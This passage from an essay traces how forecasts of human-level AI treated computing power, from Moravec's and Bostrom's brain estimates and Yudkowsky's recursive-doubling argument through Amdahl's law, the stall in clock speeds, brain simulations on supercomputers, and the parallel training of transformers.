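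Moravec then made a simple model in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation has 100 MIPS in the first year, AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. He also assumed that computing power rises in proportion to the money spent on a machine. His four scenarios divide the same hardware budget of $100 million a year among fewer and fewer people.

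| Researchers | Hardware budget for each | Year of AI in Moravec's model | Year if 5% of the program is serial | Researcher-years of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 | 17.4 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 | 16 | 140 |

The last two columns are not in Moravec's model. The serial column assumes that a machine costing a hundred times as much consists of a hundred ordinary processors working together. If 5% of the computation is serial, these do the work of only 17, and the ten researchers lose about a third of the time they had gained. So the assumption that power is proportional to cost matters, but dropping it doesn't overturn the result.

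The last column is more of a problem because ten people would have to make all the necessary discoveries with less than a hundredth of the effort. Moravec didn't think they could. He saw AI as a repeat of the trial and error by which natural intelligence evolved. Many discoveries depend on luck, so a field needs enough people to try enough things. He expected commercial competition to find the best balance between "faster typewriters and more monkeys".

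Hanson wanted to turn the model into a production function, a formula giving the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and any amount of computing power. He noted a strange consequence of assuming that researchers can be added without loss. If a million people could do in a day what a thousand do in about three years, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions once the hardware became cheap enough. Few people would endorse this plan, presumably because much research depends on earlier results. Forecasters who add up processors also assume that machines can be added without loss.

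### Bostrom's moderately fast processors

Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as the lower end of his range. For the upper end, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections between neurons) per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. This gives 2.5 × 10^17, which he stated as 10^17.

He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching 10^14 takes 6.1 doublings (log2 of 67), and reaching 10^17 takes 16.

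| Target (operations per second) | Doubling time | Date from the calculation | Bostrom's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 12 months | early 2004 | 2004 |
| 10^14 | 18 months | early 2007 | 2008 |
| 10^17 | 12 months | late 2013 | 2015 |
| 10^17 | 18 months | late 2021 | 2024 |

Bostrom's last two dates are later than the rounded target implies, but they match the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17. They are for the best machine in the world, and he thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to that much power.

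Unlike Moravec, Bostrom gave an explicit reason for adding processors together. He argued that brain-like computation is highly parallel, so it would be enough to connect "a great number of moderately fast processors" in one box or over a fast local network. He also considered running a brain simulation on volunteers' computers over the Internet, but left this out of his forecast.

A simulated brain would run in rounds. In each round, the processors would update their neurons and then send the resulting signals to each other. Bostrom assumed in his estimate that a round covers 10 milliseconds of brain activity, and he thought 1 millisecond would be fine enough for nearly everything. If a message takes a tenth of a millisecond to cross the network, a simulation running at human speed has plenty of time left in each round for computing, so latency is not much of an obstacle.

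Bandwidth could be a serious constraint. Bostrom's upper estimate is essentially a count of signals arriving at synapses. If engineers spread the neurons over the processors at random, almost every operation would need data from another processor, and the network would have to carry data about as fast as the processors could compute. To avoid this, they would have to keep neurons that communicate a lot on the same machine. In a postscript of October 1998, Bostrom called connections a bottleneck in hardware for neural networks and welcomed a new way of stacking chips that allowed more of them.

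The argument also works much better for human speed than for anything faster. With the same network, no round can be shorter than a tenth of a millisecond. The simulation could therefore run at most 100 times faster than a brain with 10-millisecond rounds, or 10 times faster than one with 1-millisecond rounds. Even raising the first AI might require more than human speed. Bostrom suggested that a machine could learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects. At human speed, its education would take as long as a child's, though its makers could copy the result afterwards.

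In another postscript, added in August 2000, Bostrom noted that IBM was planning a supercomputer called Blue Gene that would do more than 10^15 operations per second by about 2005, mainly by using a huge number of processors. He concluded that Moore's law should now refer to price-performance, which might not keep growing at the same pace as processor speed. He wrote that superintelligence depended on how much computing power one could buy for, say, $100 million, "rather than how fast individual processors are".

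This was a reasonable change for Bostrom's forecast of when machines would match a brain, but another argument in the paper depended on processor speed. Bostrom had argued that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI, even without better software, because hardware that was twice as fast would let the AI think twice as fast. After a few more doublings it would be a "weak superintelligence", with roughly human abilities but much greater speed. If the doublings come from adding processors, the AI speeds up only while computing takes up most of each round. Once messages between processors take up most of it, adding processors allows more AIs or larger ones, but not faster ones. Bostrom had excluded the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. By that standard, a thousand AIs thinking at human speed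 wouldn't obviously qualify either.

### "Staring into the Singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took the idea of faster thinking much further in his essay "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it in November 1996 in a post titled *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky 1996). *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth 2005) quotes the essay's opening, which gives three versions of Moore's law, in which computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, and finally every two subjective years of work.

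The last version is the important one. Suppose AI researchers as capable as people take two years to double the speed of computers. They then move to the new computers and think twice as fast, so two years of work takes them one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

In theory, computing speed becomes infinite four years after AIs that do research reach human level. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985.

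In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a post to the Extropians mailing list on future technology, Eugene Leitl (1996) argued that ordinary computers were already close to saturation. His reason was that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can get data from memory, was hardly rising. He expected the next jump in power only when massively parallel machines became mainstream.

If he was right, the jump would come in a form that doesn't obviously satisfy Yudkowsky's premise. The second doubling takes one year only if the same researchers finish the same thoughts in half the time. A processor that runs twice as fast meets this condition, but a cluster with twice as many processors is subject to Amdahl's argument and meets it only to the extent that the researchers' thinking can be split into parts that run in parallel.

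Suppose the AIs produce more processors instead of faster ones, and 5% of their thinking is serial. After one doubling they think 1.9 times faster, and after six they think about 15 times faster. They can never think more than 20 times faster, so two years of their work never takes less than about five weeks. The number of processors would eventually double about every five weeks, but it wouldn't become infinite after four years or at any later time. If half of their thinking were serial, a doubling could never take less than a year. The extra processors could also run more researchers, but the argument would then depend on Hanson's assumption that more people can always do the same research in proportionally less time.

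### Sixty-four computers for less than $20,000

In August 2001 Charles Hixson reread Yudkowsky's essay and put in numbers in *The Dazzle Effect* (Hixson 2001). He assumed that computer speed was doubling every 18 months in March 2001, and that each doubling would take half as long as the one before. The doublings then add up to 36 months, so the curve "goes vertical" in March 2004.

He also thought the hardware was nearly ready. He recalled that *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design proposal, gave 32 processors at 2 GHz (two billion clock cycles per second) as the minimum for a "seed AI", an AI that could improve itself. Hixson estimated that by early 2002 one could connect 64 computers at 2 GHz in a single rack for less than $20,000. A hundred metres of wall would hold many such racks, with one computer in each managing the flow of tasks and information.

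Hixson counted 64 computers as twice the minimum because 64 is twice 32. If 5% of the program is serial, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/64) = 15.4,

so the rack is about as fast as 15 computers, a quarter of its nominal power. By the delay formula, that moves a forecast by about two doublings, or three years at 18 months each. With a serial fraction of 1% the rack would act like 39 computers and the delay would be about one year. With 10% it would act like 9, and the delay would be more than four years.

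The comparison with the minimum also changes. If 5% of the work must be done serially, 32 computers run the program only 12.5 times as fast as one, and doubling their number makes it only 23% faster. Nobody knew what fraction of a seed AI's work would be serial, because nobody had written one.

Replies titled *Re: The Dazzle Effect* came within hours. Leitl (2001) again objected that memory bandwidth would limit intelligent programs, so he didn't see how putting more processors on a single bus, the shared connection to memory, would help. If the bus delivers two billion bytes per second and the program needs one byte per operation, a single processor doing two billion operations per second would use all the bandwidth. The other seven processors on the eight-processor board that Hixson had mentioned would add nothing.

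This objection is strongest against that board. Separate computers each have their own memory, so 64 of them have 64 times the memory bandwidth of one, and the network between them becomes the likely bottleneck. Leitl had doubts about the network too, because a single gigabit card could saturate the standard 32-bit connection inside a PC. He preferred many energy-efficient processors with on-chip memory and very fast links between them. For a rack built from off-the-shelf parts, he recommended either Myrinet, a specialized network, or several ordinary network links combined. He accepted parallel machines but thought Hixson had counted the processors and paid too little attention to how they would get their data.

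Yudkowsky (2001) also objected, but because the essay's doubling argument was a metaphor rather than a projection and would apply only once human-level AI researchers existed. Until then, he expected computers to keep doubling in speed every 18 months. He had made up the figure of 32 processors as an example, for an AI still in development and far short of human level. He thought that if human-level hardware were that cheap, somebody would probably have built an AI already.

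He also didn't consider hardware the main obstacle. He thought any profitable company could already afford enough of it to start developing an AI if it knew what it was doing, and that this had probably been true since 1995. Three years earlier, in a post titled *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky had claimed that he could build an AI himself with a substantial fraction of the existing Internet. This also meant adding together separate computers, with much slower connections than those in Hixson's rack.

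Yudkowsky said that only people who didn't know what they were doing would need more hardware than a human brain. Leitl had joked about a Moon made of "computronium", a hypothetical material that does nothing but compute, and Yudkowsky thought he could use that much power to evolve an intelligence by brute force within a week. Corbin (2001), in *RE: The Dazzle Effect*, doubted that anyone could keep such a process on track.

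Even this plan would need serial speed. A computer can test the members of one generation in parallel, but it has to determine which ones survived before it can produce the next. Moravec had compared his plans for robots with 400 million years of vertebrate evolution. If a generation lasts a year on average, that is 400 million generations in sequence. Finishing in a week would leave 1.5 milliseconds for each one. An engineered search might need far fewer generations, but they would still have to run one after another, however many processors the computer had.

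Hixson answered the same day. He accepted the word "metaphor" but thought the feedback had already begun, because engineers used computers in nearly every phase of chip design. He thought it was just slower, since every improvement still had to go through human engineers. That dependence weakens the premise considerably, because an engineer with a faster computer waits less for simulations but doesn't think any faster. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers working with computers from 1998. He thought it would be "way off base" to expect their progress to fall back to its 1998 level.

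To get around the limits of a cluster, Hixson also proposed that a working seed AI could spread its tasks over many computers on the Internet, as the SETI project did in its search for signals from other civilizations. The main computer would keep the tasks that were closely connected or urgent and send out the rest. He recognized that this would "drastically decrease the speed of the AI" but would let it solve harder problems. In Gustafson's terms, the extra computers would let the AI do a larger job rather than finish the same job sooner.

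Hixson admitted that he had simply put in the numbers and been shocked by the result. He had expected a date between 2005 and 2030 since reading science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's paper on the Singularity. A three-year delay from a 5% serial fraction is small compared with that 25-year range. But his date of March 2004 required every doubling to make the AI researchers think twice as fast, and he was now describing an AI that would think more slowly as it spread to more computers.

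## 2002 to 2015: clock speeds stop rising and forecasts change their unit

When Hixson and Yudkowsky argued about the 64-computer rack in 2001, both assumed that computers would keep doubling in speed about every 18 months. The chip industry had similar hopes. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* reports predictions from 2002 that processors would run at 30 GHz by 2010. Intel reached 3.8 GHz with a Pentium 4 in November 2004, but in 2010 ordinary desktop processors still ran at about 3 GHz.

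The total computing power of the largest machines still grew, and by 2005 it had passed Moravec's estimate for the human brain. Forecasters could now check what processors with that much combined power would do.

### Why smaller transistors ran faster without getting hotter

A transistor uses most of its energy when it switches. The energy of one switch is proportional to C × V², where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge it takes to change the voltage. If N transistors switch at a rate set by the clock speed f, the chip's power is proportional to

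N × C × V² × f.

All of this power ends up as heat. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out how shrinking a transistor changes these quantities. As the National Research Council explains in *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), engineers usually shrank every length by a factor of 1.4 with each generation of chips, which doubled the number of transistors on the same area. If the voltage fell by the same factor, each transistor switched 1.4 times as fast and used just over a third as much energy per switch. The same area of chip therefore used the same power, even with twice as many transistors switching 1.4 times as often.

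| Change per generation | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

The first column shows Dennard scaling. While it lasted, serial speed could rise without using more power. If the voltage stops falling, power per unit area doubles with each generation, or increases by 40% if the clock speed stays the same.

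Leakage current stopped the voltage from falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate, the terminal that controls it, rises above a threshold, but a little current leaks through even below that threshold. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues (2005) explain in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, increasing about tenfold for every 80 millivolts. This rate depends on temperature, not on the size of the transistor.

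For a 1-volt circuit, they put the best threshold voltage at about 180 millivolts, with leakage using roughly 30% as much power as switching. Another step of Dennard scaling would lower that threshold by about 50 millivolts and more than quadruple the leakage, which would then use more power than switching. Engineers could lower only the supply voltage, but then the transistors would slow down.

Current also leaked through the insulating layer at the gate once that layer was less than about seven atoms thick. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, when manufacturers redesigned the gate with new materials such as hafnium oxide. In 1997 Bostrom expected silicon technology to reach its physical limit in "about the year 2007", but he thought other technologies would take over.

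Manufacturers had also been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's rules allowed, by about a factor of two per generation. They did this largely by splitting each instruction into more, shorter stages, so that a processor could work on many instructions at once, like an assembly line. Intel's 386 had two stages, and a late version of the Pentium 4 had more than thirty. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012), a database of 790 processors, estimates that clock speeds would have reached only about 500 MHz if they had risen no faster than transistor speeds. Power per unit area rose more than 32-fold between the 386 and 2005. Air can cool a chip that uses up to about 130 watts, and Intel rated the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 at 115 watts.

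Some of the growth in serial speed before 2004 therefore came from parallel work inside a single processor. Programmers didn't have to rewrite their code to benefit from it, but they did have to for later parallel hardware.

### Two slow cores in place of one fast one

A core is a complete processor that shares a chip with others. Suppose a manufacturer replaces one core with two that each run at half the clock speed. At the same voltage, the chip uses the same power, because N doubles and f halves in the power formula. But slower circuits can run at a lower voltage, and if it is 20% lower, the chip does the same number of operations per second with 36% less power. Horowitz and colleagues recommend this trade for work that divides into independent pieces, and consider the overhead of distributing data and collecting results modest. But a chain of dependent steps takes twice as long.

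Manufacturers also had to consider Pollack's rule, that a single core's performance grows only with the square root of its complexity. Doubling a core's size makes it about 40% faster, while adding a second core can double throughput. Danowitz and colleagues found that real processors followed the rule closely. The advantage had reversed since 1967, when Amdahl's rule of thumb favoured a single larger processor.

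The National Research Council saw no alternative to parallel systems if computing performance was to keep growing, but it found that no good general way of programming them had emerged. Developers could keep two or even four cores busy by giving each a separate task, but they had mostly not learned to divide a single task among cores. The Council also expected that power would limit parallel machines within a decade.

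### How much serial speed grew after 2004

The Council estimated that single-processor performance grew about a hundredfold per decade before 2004, doubling every 18 months, but only about twofold per decade after that. By 2010 processors were about ten times slower than the old trend implied, and the Council expected the gap to reach a factor of 100 by 2020.

These figures exaggerate the stall, because the Council measured clock speed, and a processor can also get faster by doing more in each cycle. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) compares processors by their results on benchmark programs that run as a single sequence of instructions.

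| Date | Processor | Clock speed | Benchmark result | Result per GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 | 3.2 GHz | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| July 2006 | Intel Core 2 Duo E6300 | 1.9 GHz | 11.4 | 6.1 |
| May 2009 | Intel Core 2 Duo E7600 | 3.1 GHz | 21.8 | 7.1 |
| June 2011 | Intel Pentium G850 | 2.9 GHz | 31.7 | 10.9 |

Serial speed nearly quadrupled in seven years, doubling about every 3.7 years, while the clock speed fell slightly. Between 1996 and 2004, serial speed had risen 28-fold, doubling every 20 months.

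Even the slower rate may somewhat overstate how fast hardware improved. Danowitz and colleagues warn that part of the gain on such benchmarks came from better compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. On one test program, better compilers raised the score 18-fold with no change in hardware. Many published single-core results also relied on compilers that were allowed to spread the work over several cores.

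Clock speeds have risen slowly since then. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, released in 2024, reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts, about 1.6 times the clock speed of the Pentium 4 from twenty years earlier.

### Blue Gene/L passes the brain estimate

The stall in clock speeds hardly shows in the totals Bostrom was following. In a postscript of October 2005, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for the brain. This was 173 times the speed of the best machine of December 1997. Speed had doubled about every 13 months, close to the faster of his two schedules. Blue Gene/L reached this total with about 131,000 processors running at 700 MHz, less than a fifth of the Pentium 4's clock speed.

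In the same postscript, Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He wrote much the same in March 2008, and clarified that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

One explanation is that the software was missing. If so, faster machines would make little difference until somebody found the right methods, and then progress could be sudden, since the hardware would already exist. Bostrom's paper implied roughly the same thing. In 1997 he had made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to learn enough about the brain, which meant the software would not arrive until about 2012.

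Moravec's estimate may instead have been too low. In that case AI should improve as computers grow and reach human level only when they pass the true figure. Bostrom's upper estimate was 10^17 operations per second. In 2005 he added a much higher one based on Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in detail. Running that simulation in real time needed 22.8 × 10^12 operations per second, which he scaled up to about 2 × 10^19 for the whole brain. That corresponds to a million columns, or 10 billion neurons. With the 100 billion neurons he used elsewhere, the result would be ten times higher. Blue Gene/L was 8.6 doublings short of 10^17 and 16.2 short of 2 × 10^19. At 12 to 18 months per doubling, supercomputers would reach the first figure between 2014 and 2018 and the second between 2022 and 2030.

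If communication was the problem, the total was misleading because the processors couldn't exchange data fast enough for a brain-like program. Blue Gene/L would then do well at tasks that need little communication and badly at simulating large networks of neurons. More processors would help only if the connections between them also improved.

The last explanation is that AI researchers couldn't use the machine. Bostrom had allowed up to ten years between the first supercomputer of this size and AI laboratories getting the same computing power. If this explanation is right, results should have appeared by about 2015, first in the laboratories with the most money. Moravec had expected the delay to last until computing power equal to a brain's cost about $1,000, so his forecast didn't imply results in 2005 either.

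These explanations can all be partly true, and each predicts that little would happen in 2005. So Blue Gene/L refutes only the idea that 10^14 operations per second is enough by itself, which neither Moravec nor Bostrom had claimed. Testing the communication explanation required running a brain-like program on such a machine.

### A cortex the size of a cat's

In *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) simulated networks of neurons on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P machine with 147,456 processors at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Their larger network had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses, more of each than a cat's cortex has. Some of its wiring resembled that of a cat's cortex, but the network did not do what a cat's brain does.

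Computing one second of simulated brain activity took about 643 seconds for each hertz of average firing rate. That is almost 11 minutes if the neurons fired once per second on average, and more than 21 minutes if they fired twice per second.

Dawn had a nominal power of about 5 × 10^14 operations per second, which by Moravec's estimate should have been enough to run a human brain five times faster than real time. Instead, it ran a network with about a sixtieth as many neurons as a human brain, hundreds of times slower than real time.

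Parallel processing doesn't account for all of this gap, because Moravec's estimate assumed efficient programs that do the same job as groups of neurons, whereas IBM's program simulated each neuron and synapse. At one hertz the simulation delivered about 14 billion signals per second, so Dawn had some 36,000 nominal operations for every signal, compared with five in Bostrom's upper estimate. Some of the 36,000 went into updating neurons and adjusting synapses, and others were presumably lost while processors waited for data, but the slowdown alone doesn't show how many.

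Memory also limited the simulation. Bostrom had expected speed to be the bottleneck, since he thought a synapse might need only about one byte of memory. The simulation used essentially all of Dawn's 144 terabytes, or about 16 bytes per synapse.

IBM later simulated 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses on a machine with 262,144 cores. The simulation ran 388 times slower than real time at an average firing rate of 8.1 hertz. IBM reported near-perfect "weak scaling", meaning that the running time stays almost the same when the model and the machine grow together. This is the case Gustafson described, and it is encouraging for building larger simulated brains.

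Running the same brain faster is much harder. To run the 2009 network in real time at one hertz, Dawn would have needed 643 times as many processors, even if adding them caused no loss of efficiency. Each of those 95 million processors would have held about 17 neurons. If the simulation advanced in one-millisecond steps, the processors would have had to update their neurons and exchange all signals within each millisecond.

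### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, proposed comparing brains and computers by how fast they move information. Its *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit of the Graph 500 supercomputer benchmark. The benchmark program builds a huge random network of points and links. It starts from one point and visits all the neighbours, then all of their neighbours, until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of links it follows per second. The program does very little arithmetic, so its speed depends mainly on how quickly the machine can fetch links from memory or from other processors.

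In a brain the links are synapses, and a signal follows one each time a neuron fires. AI Impacts multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by an average of 0.1 to 2 signals per second, which gives

0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

Bostrom's upper estimate implies 5 × 10^16 signals per second, at least 78 times as many. Most of the difference comes from his assumption that neurons fire 100 times per second.

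Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore, topped the Graph 500 list of November 2014 with 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, slightly above the bottom of the range for the brain and about a thirtieth of the top. If communication is the main bottleneck, the largest machines of 2014 may already have been fast enough, and were at most about thirty times too slow.

Matching the brain would also have been expensive, costing between $4,700 and $170,000 per hour at $0.26 per hour for a billion TEPS. AI Impacts guessed that the price of TEPS fell tenfold every four years, and concluded that matching the brain would cost less than $100 per hour in roughly seven to fourteen years, or between about 2021 and 2028.

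AI Impacts preferred this measure for several reasons. Signals between neurons are easier to count than "operations" inside them, and much of the brain's energy goes into sending signals. As a computer grows, the number of connections it needs for fast communication grows faster than the number of processors. In 2014 researchers usually ran a neural network on a single machine because communication between machines was so slow. Because individual processors were improving more slowly than computing was getting cheaper, AI Impacts expected communication to become a very large bottleneck as networks grew.

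But following a link may be much less work than handling a signal in a working brain. AI Impacts assumed that the two are equivalent, and described the result as a lower bound on the communication needed for a simulation. Dawn's 14 billion signals per second are far below Sequoia's score. Sequoia was a newer and larger machine, but the gap still suggests that simulating realistic neurons takes much more work than following links. The largest Graph 500 networks had about twenty times as many points as the brain has neurons, but the average neuron has over a hundred times as many links as a point in the benchmark. AI Impacts didn't expect this difference to matter much, since search time depends mainly on the total number of links. The brain may even be easier, because more of its connections are local.

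TEPS, like operations per second, measures throughput. It accounts for limited bandwidth but not for latency or depth. A machine that followed as many links per second as a brain but took a full second to deliver each signal would have the same TEPS score as the brain. If the hundred-step argument is right, that machine would take more than a minute to recognise a face.

### What price-performance hides

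The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity in 2045, included a chart of clock speeds in his evidence for exponential growth. According to the source note for *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the curve's final values, for 2001 to 2016, came from the 2002 edition of an industry roadmap, so most of them were projections made just before clock speeds stopped rising.

Kurzweil's forecast survived because it relied on price-performance. He traced price-performance back through vacuum tubes and relays to the start of the twentieth century, and argued that a new technology had taken over whenever an old one reached its limits. The National Research Council accepted that performance had grown exponentially throughout the century, but considered his exact numbers debatable. It was less sure about growth in the twenty-first century, because single processors were approaching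 their limits and parallel programming had not been broadly successful.

After 2004, it began to matter whether forecasts used serial speed or price-performance. If price-performance had kept doubling every 18 months from February 2004, a fixed sum would have bought 30 times as much computing power by June 2011. Each processor was only 3.9 times faster, so the rest of the gain would have required 7.6 times as many processors. By Amdahl's law, that many processors would make a program that is 5% serial only 5.7 times faster, which would put it about seven months behind the forecast.

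If both trends continued until 2024, the same sum would buy 10,000 times the original power, as 250 processors that are each 41 times faster. The program would gain only as much from the 250 processors as from 19 used fully, so it would reach the forecast performance more than five and a half years late. In this case the delay grows with the length of the forecast, but a forecaster checking in 2011 would hardly have noticed it.

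On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI forecasts, some commenters around 2012 counted the stall in clock speeds as evidence against Kurzweil. One commenter, whose median date for roughly human-level AI was near the end of the century, cited the stall along with slow progress in brain imaging and Moravec's failed predictions. But he also cited slow gains in software and an approaching limit on transistor size, so it's unclear how much serial speed affected his date. Another commenter considered that date enormously optimistic, because it would leave much more time to prepare, and expected simulated human brains before 2100.

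Other commenters used the stall to test Yudkowsky's idea that faster computers would speed up the design of the next computers. Engineers simulate a new chip on existing ones before they build it. One commenter argued that if those simulations were long serial computations, progress in chips should have slowed sharply when clock speeds stopped rising. It hadn't, so he concluded that the simulations must run in parallel. But if parallel simulation were the bottleneck, Intel could have got ahead of Moore's law by buying more computers, and he doubted that it would have failed to do so.

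A software developer replied that simulators and compilers had moved to parallel machines when they had to, and that companies buy only as much computing as is worth the money. If engineers spend 30% of their time waiting for simulations, even infinitely fast computers would make them only about 1.4 times as productive. Computers twice as fast would be on sale within a year or two, which made buying a large cluster right away less attractive.

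The first commenter also considered what would happen if AI replaced the engineers. If a year of progress in chips includes a month of unavoidable computer time, engineers who think infinitely fast would still need that month, so progress would be 12 times faster. This is Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of one twelfth. The developer knew the problem from his own work on large software projects. If he thought and wrote code much faster, he would soon spend nearly all his time waiting for the compiler.

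## 2012 to 2021: neural networks suited to parallel processors

In 2012, eight years after clock speeds stopped rising, a neural network called AlexNet beat every other entry in a contest to identify objects in photographs. According to *TBD* (2018), a study of how computers train such networks, AlexNet took six days to train on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Training would have taken months on ordinary processors.

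A graphics card contains a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with many simple processors that do the same operation on different data. The Connection Machine worked in much the same way, and Moravec had got only as much computing from 4,096 of its processors as from two workstations. Other groups had trained neural networks on GPUs before 2012, but doing so became the usual method after AlexNet. Neural networks could use all of a GPU's processors because nearly all of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication.

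### Why matrix multiplication divides so well

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts about AI hardware, explains that engineers designed GPUs to multiply matrices quickly because drawing polygons on a screen requires it. Neural networks also multiply matrices. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, so a whole layer can process many examples by multiplying a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights.

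Suppose both matrices have 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. Their product has about a million entries, and each entry is a sum of 1,024 small products. No small product depends on any other, so a machine with enough processors could compute all of the roughly one billion small products in one step. Adding them in pairs takes ten more steps. The work (W) is about 2.1 billion operations and the depth (D) is 11 steps, which gives a parallelism (W/D) of about 195 million.

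Matrix multiplication is also less vulnerable to Leitl's objection about memory bandwidth. In this example the two matrices hold only about two million numbers, and each number is used in 1,024 multiplications. A chip that keeps fetched numbers nearby can do about a thousand operations for each number it fetches. The data also moves in the same pattern every time, whereas Moravec's program repeatedly had to align its two grids in new ways.

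The layers still have to run in order, since each one needs the output of the layer before. But a network with 50 layers requires only 50 matrix multiplications in sequence, and each involves an enormous amount of work that can be done in parallel.

### Reading a whole text at once

Until 2017, researchers mostly used recurrent networks for text. A recurrent network reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token it updates a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and it needs the old list to compute the new one. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps in sequence, however many processors there are. Processing many texts at once uses more processors, but Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues pointed out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) that memory limits how many long texts can be processed together.

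"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) proposed the transformer, a network without recurrence. For each token, a self-attention layer compares the token's position with the other positions, turns the results into weights, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. All the comparisons can run at the same time, as matrix multiplications.

During training, a transformer can predict every token of a 1,000-token text in parallel, because the whole text is already available. To predict the tenth token, the network uses the nine real tokens before it, so it doesn't have to wait for its own earlier predictions. A "mask" sets the attention weights for all later positions to zero, which prevents the network from using the tokens it is meant to predict. A transformer can't work in parallel this way when it writes new text, because it needs each token before it can choose the next.

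The table compares one layer of each kind for a text of n tokens, each represented by d numbers. The formulas are from Vaswani and colleagues and leave out constant factors. The examples use d = 512, the value in their standard model.

| | Recurrent layer | Self-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | n × d² | n² × d |
| Operations in sequence | proportional to n | constant |
| Total for 50 tokens | 13 million | 1.3 million |
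| Total for 1,000 tokens | 262 million | 512 million |

The number of steps is constant only if a whole matrix multiplication counts as one operation. By the stricter measure of depth, adding 1,000 weighted values takes ten steps, compared with 1,000 for the recurrent layer.

Self-attention needs less work and less depth than a recurrent network for texts shorter than d tokens. It needs more work for longer texts, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that this makes it prohibitively slow for very long ones. A transformer reading 1,000 tokens does about twice the work of a recurrent network but avoids a chain of 1,000 sequential steps. The extra work would make it slower on a single processor, but it is much faster on a GPU, which can do the work in parallel.

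Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in 3.5 days on eight GPUs. It translated English into German better than any earlier system, and its training took about 30% of the computation used to train the best previous group of models.

### Training steps and batches

Even a transformer must be trained one step at a time. In each step, the network makes predictions for a batch of examples, and the computer measures how wrong they are, which is called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers, mostly weights) were slightly different, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The next step starts from the new parameters, so it can't begin until this one is finished. The standard transformer took 100,000 such steps of about 0.4 seconds each.

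The simplest way to use more processors is data parallelism. Every processor gets a copy of the network and a share of the batch. The processors then average their gradients, and all copies make the same update. With twice as many processors, the batch can be twice as large and each step takes about the same time, as long as communication is fast. Training finishes sooner only if the larger batch makes more progress per step.

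The gradient computed from a batch is an estimate of the gradient for all the data. Doubling a small batch makes this estimate much more reliable, but doubling a very large one hardly changes it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out the batch size beyond which adding examples brings little improvement.

Let G be the true gradient and Σ the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples, which describes how much they scatter around G. Adding up the variances for all parameters gives the trace of Σ, written tr(Σ). The gradient noise scale, in its simple form, is

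B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|².

Averaging the gradient over B examples divides its variance by B, so the noise scale, B_simple, is the batch size at which the variance equals the squared length of the true gradient. If the variance across single examples is 1,000 times that squared length, the noise scale is 1,000 examples.

To connect this with progress, suppose the network moves a distance set by ε against the estimated gradient. The expected change in the loss is approximately

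−ε|G|² + ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B),

where H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves. The first term is the gain from moving in the right direction. The second is the cost of overshooting, and the part of it that comes from noise shrinks as the batch grows. With the best choice of ε,

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG).

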